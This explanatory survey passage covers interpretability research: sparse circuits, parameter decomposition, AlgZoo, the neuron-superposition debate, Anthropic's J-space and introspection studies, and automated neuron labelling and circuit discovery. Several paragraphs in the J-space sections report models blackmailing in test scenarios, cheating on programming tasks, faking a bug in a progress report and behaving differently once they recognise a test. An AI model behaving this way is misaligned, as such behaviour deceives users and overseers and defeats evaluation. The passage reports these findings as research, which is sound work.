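One response to this difficulty is to train models that are easier to analyze. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small models in which nearly all the weights, the parameters that connect one part to another, are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to follow. A typical task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task needs only about half a dozen channels and neurons. A channel is one slot in the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The circuit first separates single from double quotation marks, then finds the opening mark and copies its type.

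People can check such a circuit link by link, but its small size measures only how simple it is. The circuit explains a model that OpenAI built for the purpose, so it doesn't show how an existing model closes quotation marks. Purpose-built models also take much more compute to train than ordinary ones of the same ability.

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three conditions for the parts a model is split into: they must add up to the model's original parameters, as few as possible should be needed for any input, and each should be as simple as possible. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied an improved method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

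Their parts are very simple, each reading one direction in the activations and writing one direction. For example, a part that reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 2) turns the activation (3, 5) into (0, 6), because the activation has 3 units of the first direction. The method found 9,972 working parts, of which the model needed an average of 205, or 2.1 percent, at each position in a text.

The important question is which parts count as "needed". Suppose part A raises a word's score by 3 and part B lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a lenient test would count neither as needed, even though removing only A lowers the score by 3. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted parts as unneeded only if removing them in any combination, wholly or partly, left the output unchanged. They couldn't try every combination, so during training they used random ones and ones an algorithm chose to do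 as much damage as possible. Wang and colleagues had searched for damaging combinations only after they had their circuit.

The table shows how well the decomposed model predicted text.

| What remains of the model | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts together | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with the others shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
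| Needed parts only, by various thresholds | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8 to 12% |

The last row is the relevant one for a short explanation, because an explanation that has to keep all the parts isn't much of a simplification. The compute score in that row is about the same as that of OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4, but the autoencoder replaced only one layer, while these parts make up the whole model except the tables that turn words into numbers and back, which were left intact.

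The decomposition failed under harsher tests. The difference between its predictions and the original model's, measured by KL divergence, was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 40 after 320 steps. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives 67. The researchers note that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but it is unclear how much robustness is enough. Some parts also seemed to do two unrelated jobs.

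The method has two advantages over transcoders. It also decomposes attention layers, including computations spread over several heads, and researchers can use the resulting parts to edit the model. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, changed how their model predicts emoticons. In a post presenting *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. Such models are often thousands of times larger than the one the team has decomposed.

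### AlgZoo: what would full understanding be?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, starts with very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC argues that researchers who want to understand models with billions of parameters should first find it easy to understand models with a few hundred.

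ARC's standard for an explanation is that it must let researchers work out how accurate the network is from its parameters, without running it on examples. ARC's smallest case study illustrates this with a ten-parameter network that reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and picks the second-largest, which in this case is the smaller. The researchers wrote an ideal version by hand that is always right. After it reads both numbers, its two neurons hold max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁). If x₀ is 3 and x₁ is 1, the neurons hold 0 and 2, and because the second is larger, the network picks the second number.

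The trained network does almost the same, but in some regions it compares multiples of x₀ and x₁ whose coefficients match only to about 1 part in 2,048. It therefore gives the wrong answer when the two numbers are extremely close. ARC used the geometry to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

To count as full understanding, an explanation must also be short. ARC measures its length by adding up the "surprise" in it, in bits, where one bit is the surprise of guessing a coin toss correctly. Checking the signs and sizes of parameters added 14 bits, four comparisons added 4, and the near-equality added 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much as training had to put into the network. This rule excludes explanations that just list every case, because in deeper networks the number of cases grows exponentially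 and the list would soon be longer than the network's parameters.

A 32-parameter network was harder to understand, but ARC thinks it has more or less succeeded. The next network it studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC worked out formulas for five neurons, one of which holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have denser connections. ARC also built a 22-neuron network by hand that uses the same idea and gets 99 percent right, but this doesn't explain how the trained network works.

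ARC's open challenge is to estimate that network's accuracy as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat because its typical error with 10,000 random lists is √(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. Several readers tried the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a simple formula that fits four neurons very closely, with an R² of 0.992, but had not looked at ten of the others. Another described how a spiral pattern in the neurons' values encodes position. Someone asked in reply whether this description could be turned into an accuracy estimate derived from the weights, and the reader was still working on that.

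The standard matters for failures too rare to turn up in samples, which Olah also hoped to rule out, though it may seem excessive for these networks, since anyone can measure their accuracy. It does not test whether a person learns anything. An algorithm might estimate accuracy very well without producing an account that people can follow, and ARC itself says that its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability".

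### Was superposition a mistake?

In October 2026, Cammarata offered a much more optimistic view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers moved to learned dictionaries because they had misread the evidence about neurons. The argument is credible partly because Cammarata produced some of that evidence.

The old argument rested on neurons that seemed to have unrelated functions, such as one in the vision model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign of superposition. If they were right, the mix of functions in any one neuron is nearly arbitrary, and researchers must separate those functions before they can study the network.

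Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and adds related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated.

The two accounts make different predictions about small networks. If superposition is right, a smaller network should mix more unrelated things. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in a version with architectural improvements and the same size and training data. Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition.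 In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons so that it could be recovered later, but Cammarata found that nothing later in the network uses that combination.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and each sign is called a "neuron pole". Audits suggest that about 90 percent of these poles have one main function, 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. OpenAI's 2023 project to label neurons automatically, which Cammarata started, found only about 1.7 percent of the neurons it studied interpretable.

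Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the 90 percent figure, which depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The tool also made mistakes because it looked only at preceding text, and so missed that the neuron often fires when the next word is "boat". Cammarata included a single number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. Counting poles is also generous in one respect, because a neuron with one job on its positive side and an unrelated job on its negative side counts as two clean poles.

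The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea more formally on another Qwen model. AI agents wrote a description of what each neuron does, and a second model used the description to tell text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a vague description such as "boats" would often be enough. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations that a model had simulated from the description. Where the neuron is strongly active, this undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

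They also found that removing the weakest 92 percent of activations raised prediction loss by 2.9 percent. Even a small rise in loss can mean that a model has lost a substantial part of what it learned. In the 67-million-parameter model from Goodfire's own work on parameters, a rise of that size would take the loss from 2.71 to about 2.79, which corresponds to between 27 and 82 percent of the training compute. The conversion will be different for Qwen.

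In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These results are compatible with the claim that a neuron has one job, but they mean that a complete explanation of one word predicted by a large model would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if every label were correct. The group plans to test the 90 percent figure separately.

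Other evidence supports Cammarata's view of what neurons do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on questions about password-cracking software and on questions about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", which begins the name of the program John the Ripper and is also the name of the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

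Even so, a network could have superposition even if each of its neurons had one clear role. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can also respond to several things without superposition. For example, features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) each involve both neurons, but they don't interfere because they are at right angles. Conversely, features can overlap even if every neuron has a single job. Goodfire's small model has 3,072 neurons in each layer, and they all write to the same list of 768 numbers. At most 768 directions in that list can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs must overlap, however clear their roles are. Cammarata's evidence is strong against arbitrary mixtures inside the vision neurons, but it is much weaker evidence about overlap in this shared list.

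testingthewaters argues that how interpretable a neuron looks also depends on the prompts researchers test it on, but one of the original reasons for the research was to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has tested.

A good label for every neuron would still fall well short of ARC's standard. In the 432-parameter network, ARC has gone beyond labels to approximate formulas for five of the 16 neurons, but it still can't derive the network's accuracy from them.

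## What can basic research learn about models without explaining every part?

Researchers can also describe a model at a higher level than its neurons and circuits. They ask what information the model holds while it works, which tasks depend on that information, and whether the model can report it. They can answer these questions without explaining every part, as long as they test the answers by changing activations and measuring the effect.

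The main example so far is Anthropic's July 2026 work on the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) takes its central idea from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. The researchers argue that a small part of Claude's activations plays a similar role.

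### How the Jacobian lens works

Each layer of a language model adds to a running list of numbers, which the model converts after the last layer into a score for every possible next token. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same conversion at an earlier layer. It works fairly well in late layers but less well in earlier ones, where the model represents the same concepts in different directions.

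The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. Researchers compute how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ would change the final-layer activation, both at the same position and at all later ones. The table of these sensitivities is a Jacobian. They then average it over positions and over 1,000 short texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

To read h_ℓ,t, the activation at layer ℓ and position t, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual final steps. This gives a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

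Averaging over texts reduces the influence of effects that hold in only some of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation has only two numbers. In three texts, raising the first number by 1 changes the later score for "spider" by 1, 2 and 3, while raising the second by 1 changes it by −4, 0 and 4. The averages are 2 and 0, so the direction for "spider" is (2, 0), and the activation (1.5, 3) gets a spider score of 3. With the third text alone, the direction would be (3, 4) and the score 16.5, mostly because of the second number, whose effect in that text doesn't hold in the other two.

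Another alternative, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output and tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a question about the colour of Mars, the J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens gives "red" from about 38 percent of the way through the model.

The J-space consists of activations that are sums of a few of these token directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in Claude's activations, so most of what the model represents lies outside it.

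### Report and reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high on the J-lens list just before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". They built the lens from effects on what the model says, so this result is partly true by construction.

In a stricter test, the researchers found a concept's representation without using the lens. They recorded the activation when the model was about to talk about the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Finally, they scaled the two parts to equal size and repeated the swap with each.

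They ran a similar test on reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the matching answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On a set of 90 questions, the researchers also split the representation of the unspoken step into two parts.

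| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five when the model names its choice | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the separate representation | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is the most informative. It shows that the remainder has some effect on reasoning, but nearly all of that effect disappears if later layers can't write the concept back into the J-space.

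Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number. If the spider swap had worked only because the direction for "spider" also contains a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. In the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 also reached the top of the list in the order the calculation requires.

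If the J-space is a shared workspace, swapping one concept for another there should work across many uses of the concept. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers for the capital, the language and the continent. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words did especially badly. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

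### Tasks that bypass the J-space

A model can use the same information without passing it through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French when asked to name it, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

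An experiment with line lengths gave a similar result. A model that continues a text with fixed-width lines has to track roughly how many characters fit on a line, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so. When the researchers asked the model for the count, numbers appeared. A swap changed its answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not move the line breaks.

They also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification barely dropped. Translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

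### A better lens

The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, and some of the lists it produces make no sense. It also finds almost nothing in the first third of the model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to detect it.

Later work suggests that the lens is at least partly to blame. The R-lens computes the sensitivities differently, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for eight models, reports that it gives cleaner readings in early layers. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) built on it with the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. The original J-lens weights every position equally, including some with very noisy sensitivities. The J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly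 discard the bad groups. It also filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

### Introspection and emotion concepts

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025) combined a psychological question with interventions to test whether models can notice changes to their own activations. The researchers added the direction for a concept to a model's activations, told the model that they might have implanted a thought, and asked what it detected. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models at this, identified the concept in only about 20 percent of trials, even at the best layer and strength. In another test, the researchers put an out-of-place word into the model's answer. The model usually said it hadn't intended the word, but it was more likely to say it had if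 they also added the matching concept to its earlier activations. The model's account of its own intention therefore depends on its internal state as well as the text.

Gurnee and colleagues adapted the first test to find which parts of the network it relies on. They identified the 1 percent of attention heads, within the J-space's main layers, that best copy J-space content from one position to another. Switching those heads off cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 percent, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. In this version, however, the researchers started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The result therefore concerns whether the model can name the thought, and provides little evidence about whether it would have noticed one.

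In their emotion study, published in April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to 171 emotions. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion and averaged the activations. Steering toward desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks, while steering toward calm made both less likely.

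These directions affect behaviour, but that doesn't mean Claude is desperate. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the study found the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character or the assistant. A simpler reading, which predicts the blackmail equally well, is that the model has a concept of desperation and that activating it makes the model write and act as desperate people do.

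### From cognition to generalisation

Developers can train a model on only a small share of the situations it will encounter. If researchers knew which internal concepts training had changed, and which of the model's decisions depend on those concepts, they might be able to predict how it will behave in the other situations.

Gurnee and colleagues tested a prediction from their own theory. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it in what it would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation, even when nobody asks what it would say. They took 10,000 partly finished tasks, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained Haiku 4.5 only on the reflection that followed. The reflections drew on the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

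They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one, and the model had to write a progress report. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. In a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive the user, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions raised it to 0.23. In this test, the removal also worsened the untrained model's score, so some of the increase may come from general damage to the model.

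Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic asked to review the work, liked this experiment but thought it provided little evidence for the theory. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he argues that various theories of how language models work could have motivated it. Many people would expect a model trained to write about honesty during a task to become more honest at that task. The removal experiment is better evidence because it identifies directions that the improvement depends on.

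Gurnee and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained first on documents about cheating in programming tasks and then with reinforcement learning. On ordinary programming requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens as the model began to answer. These words already appeared after training on the documents alone. They did not appear on requests unrelated to programming, which matches where the model misbehaved. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew how the training had generalised, so a real test would be to predict the behaviour from the activations before observing it. Nanda also suspects that this kind of misalignment is easy to detect with a single direction.

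### Do the psychological labels add anything?

Nanda accepts the central finding but describes it more plainly, as a working memory for intermediate results. A model that solves a problem in several steps must store the early results somewhere. Keeping a result in one consistent direction is efficient if many circuits use it, while a result that only one circuit uses can have a private format. This description explains the examples of the spider, the sum and the swap of France for China, as well as why the line-break task can bypass the J-space, without any theory of consciousness.

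Workspace theory made a more specific prediction about ambiguous input. In the brain, information is thought to enter the workspace abruptly, with one interpretation prevailing. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending the input for two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, where the lens also starts to give meaningful lists, the activation switched abruptly from one country to the other as the blend changed. They measured this without the J-lens, which makes it one of the better results for the theory. However, they cite earlier work that found similarly sharp boundaries in middle layers, so such jumps may be common in networks for reasons unrelated to a workspace.

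The distinction between "flexible" and "automatic" tasks is less well supported. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not depending on it. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, and no task could contradict it.

Some labels may also describe the prompt more than the model. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, "damn" appeared in the lens in 82 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent before the training that turned it into an assistant. They tentatively interpret this as the model noticing that it failed to suppress the thought, but say it could be a response to the instruction itself. Trials in which suppression succeeded would help distinguish between these explanations.

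A blackmail test is open to a similar doubt. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". This fits the earlier finding that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests. Nanda thinks this explanation is probably partly right, but points out that removing the directions may only stop the model from *writing* that the scenario is a test, which would then affect the rest of its reasoning.

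Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. Both are neuroscientists who work on the theory, and some of the experiments answered questions they had asked Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge large differences. For example, the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, whereas a language model processes each token in one pass through its layers. The theory helped researchers choose experiments, but most of the results don't depend on it.

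### Do the findings hold in other models?

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated parts of the work on another of Alibaba's models, Qwen 3.6 27B. They needed only 25 texts to build a usable lens. Nanda says the core claims held up, but the detailed results were mixed. The tests with foreign-language prompts and misspelled words worked, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. The division into early, middle and late layers was less clean.

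On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the result could not show that Qwen uses the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy because they used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed altogether. Claude's results on these tests were among those that had most impressed him, and he can't say whether they failed on Qwen because of an error in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

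The team also found that Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, appeared in the lens on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines of poetry. When the researchers steered the model away from these phrases, it was more likely to miss a pun. For example, given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The prompts were hand-picked and the finding is preliminary, but it suggests that a lens can sometimes reveal what kind of processing a model has started, as well as the concepts it holds.

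*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the comparison to models that process images. It finds that the J-lens directions of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation, and a supplement extends the result to video models. This is evidence that different models arrange concepts in similar positions relative to one another. Testing whether a vision model also uses those directions as a workspace would require swaps and removals like those done in Claude.

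## How can the parts of a network be found and labelled automatically?

Wang and colleagues ran a long series of experiments by hand to find 26 attention heads, but a dictionary for one commercial model can hold millions of features, too many to examine this way. Researchers have therefore automated both labelling each neuron or feature and finding the connections that make up a circuit. In the procedures below, people design the experiment once and software repeats it for every part, whereas some newer AI agents design their own experiments.

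### OpenAI's labels for GPT-2

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each neuron, GPT-4 first reads passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation at each token, and proposes a short explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict the activation at each token of a passage shown without activations. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

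Suppose that a neuron reads the sentence "The cat chased a mouse", and that GPT-4 makes predictions from two rival explanations, "animals" and "cats".

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "animals" | Predicted from "cats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| chased | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mouse | 6 | 10 | 0 |

The real activations average 3 and the "animals" predictions average 4. Subtract each average from its column, multiply the two columns token by token, and add the products, which gives 80. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' summed squares, 56 and 120:

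80 / √(56 × 120) ≈ 0.98

The same calculation for "cats" gives 50 / √(56 × 80) ≈ 0.75, so "animals" scores higher. Predicting 10 instead of 8 lowers the score only a little because correlation measures the pattern and ignores the overall scale. But we can't tell from these five tokens whether the neuron is also active on "horse".

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. A later count found about 1,700, or 0.6 percent of all the neurons. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them, but people still wrote better explanations. A low score could therefore result from a bad explanation or an unreadable neuron. Cammarata now estimates that the share of readable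 neurons is far higher.

### Stricter tests of the best labels

A high score also turned out to be weak evidence. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8. They had another model list words and phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated each neuron and checked whether these fitted the label.

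Neurons were active on 64 percent of the text that fitted the labels GPT-4 gave them, and the labels fitted only 50 percent of the text that activated the neurons. For example, one neuron was labelled as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, but it was active on "Einstein" and not on "Stephen Hawking". The labels were still informative, since they scored 0.56 on a measure combining the two percentages, compared with 0 for labels assigned at random.

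OpenAI's scoring missed such errors because it used only ten passages for each neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If 1 passage in 1,000 contains "2001", that will happen about 0.5 percent of the time, so the wrong label will almost always get a perfect score.

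Some labels were also too vague to test properly. More than 30 percent contained the phrase "related to", and a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" could mean all Italian food or only pizza toppings.

### Labelling millions of features

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, extended the method to sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, write a label for each feature from 40 short passages that activate it. They replaced OpenAI's scoring with easier questions. In "detection", a model reads the label and decides which of several passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with certain words marked and decides whether the feature is active on the marked words.

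Yes-or-no questions are much cheaper to ask, and they suit these features because the features are inactive on nearly all text. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, but between $3,600 and $18,700 by OpenAI's method. Checking the labels costs far more than writing them, which costs only about $200 per million features. In July 2024, EleutherAI put the cost of a complete run on 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

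The table shows the median accuracy of the labels. Half of the test passages activate the feature, so guessing gives about 50 percent.

| Parts labelled | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with random labels | 51% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B, the 32 most active neurons per token | 62% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 73% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 76% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the 32 most active neurons per token | 55% | 53% |
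| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 81% | 83% |

On a sample of 100 features, labels written by people scored 75 percent on fuzzing and 74 percent on detection, about the same as the labels from Llama. A stronger labelling model might therefore not help much, and the remaining errors may come from features that have no short description or from mistakes by the scoring model.

The choice of examples affected how well the labels scored. One feature is active on many kinds of buffer, as well as on "buff" and "Buffy", the television character. When the labelling model was given only the strongest examples, it wrote a neat definition of a buffer, which scored 74 percent on detection. When it was given examples from the whole range of activations, it wrote a clumsier label that included Buffy and scored 93 percent. But the wider range can also hide a pattern. For another feature, which concerned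 food, often leftovers, the label's detection score fell from 89 to 54 percent when weak examples were included.

Even when a label is 80 percent accurate, most predictions that its feature is active will be wrong, because most features are active on less than 0.1 percent of text. Suppose a researcher uses a label to predict whether a feature is active, and is right for 80 percent of active passages and 80 percent of inactive ones. If the feature is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, the researcher will correctly identify 80 of them but also wrongly mark 19,980 inactive passages as active. Only about 1 in 250 of the marked passages will be active. A researcher can use such a label to choose features to study, but not to predict when a feature will be active.

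More recent figures are higher. Tigges and colleagues report 95 percent for neurons in a Qwen model, using a test much like detection. However, AI agents wrote the labels, and the model, text and scorer were also different. Such differences matter a great deal, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automatic label scores to choices in the pipeline.

The scoring also relies on one language model to judge the work of another. *C²R* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini as the judge and reports that its answers matched people's 97.3 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. That is reassuring about the judge, but a low score still doesn't show what went wrong. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bad labels from bad features. A label may miss a shared spelling pattern or topic, in which case a better prompt could repair it. Or the autoencoder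 may have split one concept arbitrarily, so that, for example, one feature is active on some mathematical terms and a second feature on the rest. Each feature looks fine alone, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared. Kim and colleagues therefore compare labels from three models on three scores and have researchers inspect selected cases by hand.

### ACDC: finding a circuit by removing connections

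A researcher looking for a circuit first chooses a behaviour and prompts that show it, then decides which parts of the network to treat as units, and then repeatedly patches activations to see which connections matter. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the last step with an algorithm called ACDC.

One of their test behaviours was completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Each prompt needs a corrupted partner in which the behaviour is absent. Here it is a similar sentence with a start year ending in 01, which rules out almost no completions. ACDC then works as follows:

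1. Start with all the connections in the network, and begin at the output.
2. Take one connection into the current component and replace the values passing along it with those from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further the predictions have moved from those of the full model, using KL divergence. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
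4. When all the connections into that component have had their turn, move to the next component back, until none are left.

On this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the result included all five types of component in their circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, and the method doesn't determine which threshold is right.

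ACDC's main weakness is that it never reconsiders a removal. Suppose either of two connections, A and B, can carry a name to the output. If ACDC tests A first, B compensates and the output doesn't change, so ACDC removes A permanently. It then keeps B, which has become essential. Testing B first would have kept A instead. Conmy and colleagues report a case in which the order of testing affected the result. ACDC also tended to miss parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, and it was sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts. On two tiny networks whose algorithms the researchers knew exactly, ACDC did badly with corrupted prompts but found the circuit perfectly when the researchers set activations to zero.

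For real language models, there is no exact answer to compare ACDC's circuits with. Circuits found by hand may contain unnecessary connections and lack important ones, so ACDC's agreement with them shows that it can replace much of the manual work, but not that either circuit is complete.

### Faster approximations

Exact patching needs at least one run of the model for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once from the slope of the output score:

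estimated effect = (corrupted activation − original activation) × slope at the original activation

This works if the slope stays about the same between the two activations. For example, a connection might raise the score by 1 for each unit of activation up to 2.5 and have no further effect above that. If the original activation is 5 and the corrupted one is 0, patching lowers the score by 2.5. But the slope at 5 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. A refinement called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two activations. At 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.4, so the estimated drop is 5 × 0.4 = 2, much closer to the actual 2.5.

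Such errors occur in real models. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that the simple estimate understated the effect of one key head in the indirect-object circuit by a factor of 4.4. The paper's correction uses the curvature of the score as well as the slope.

### The MIB benchmark

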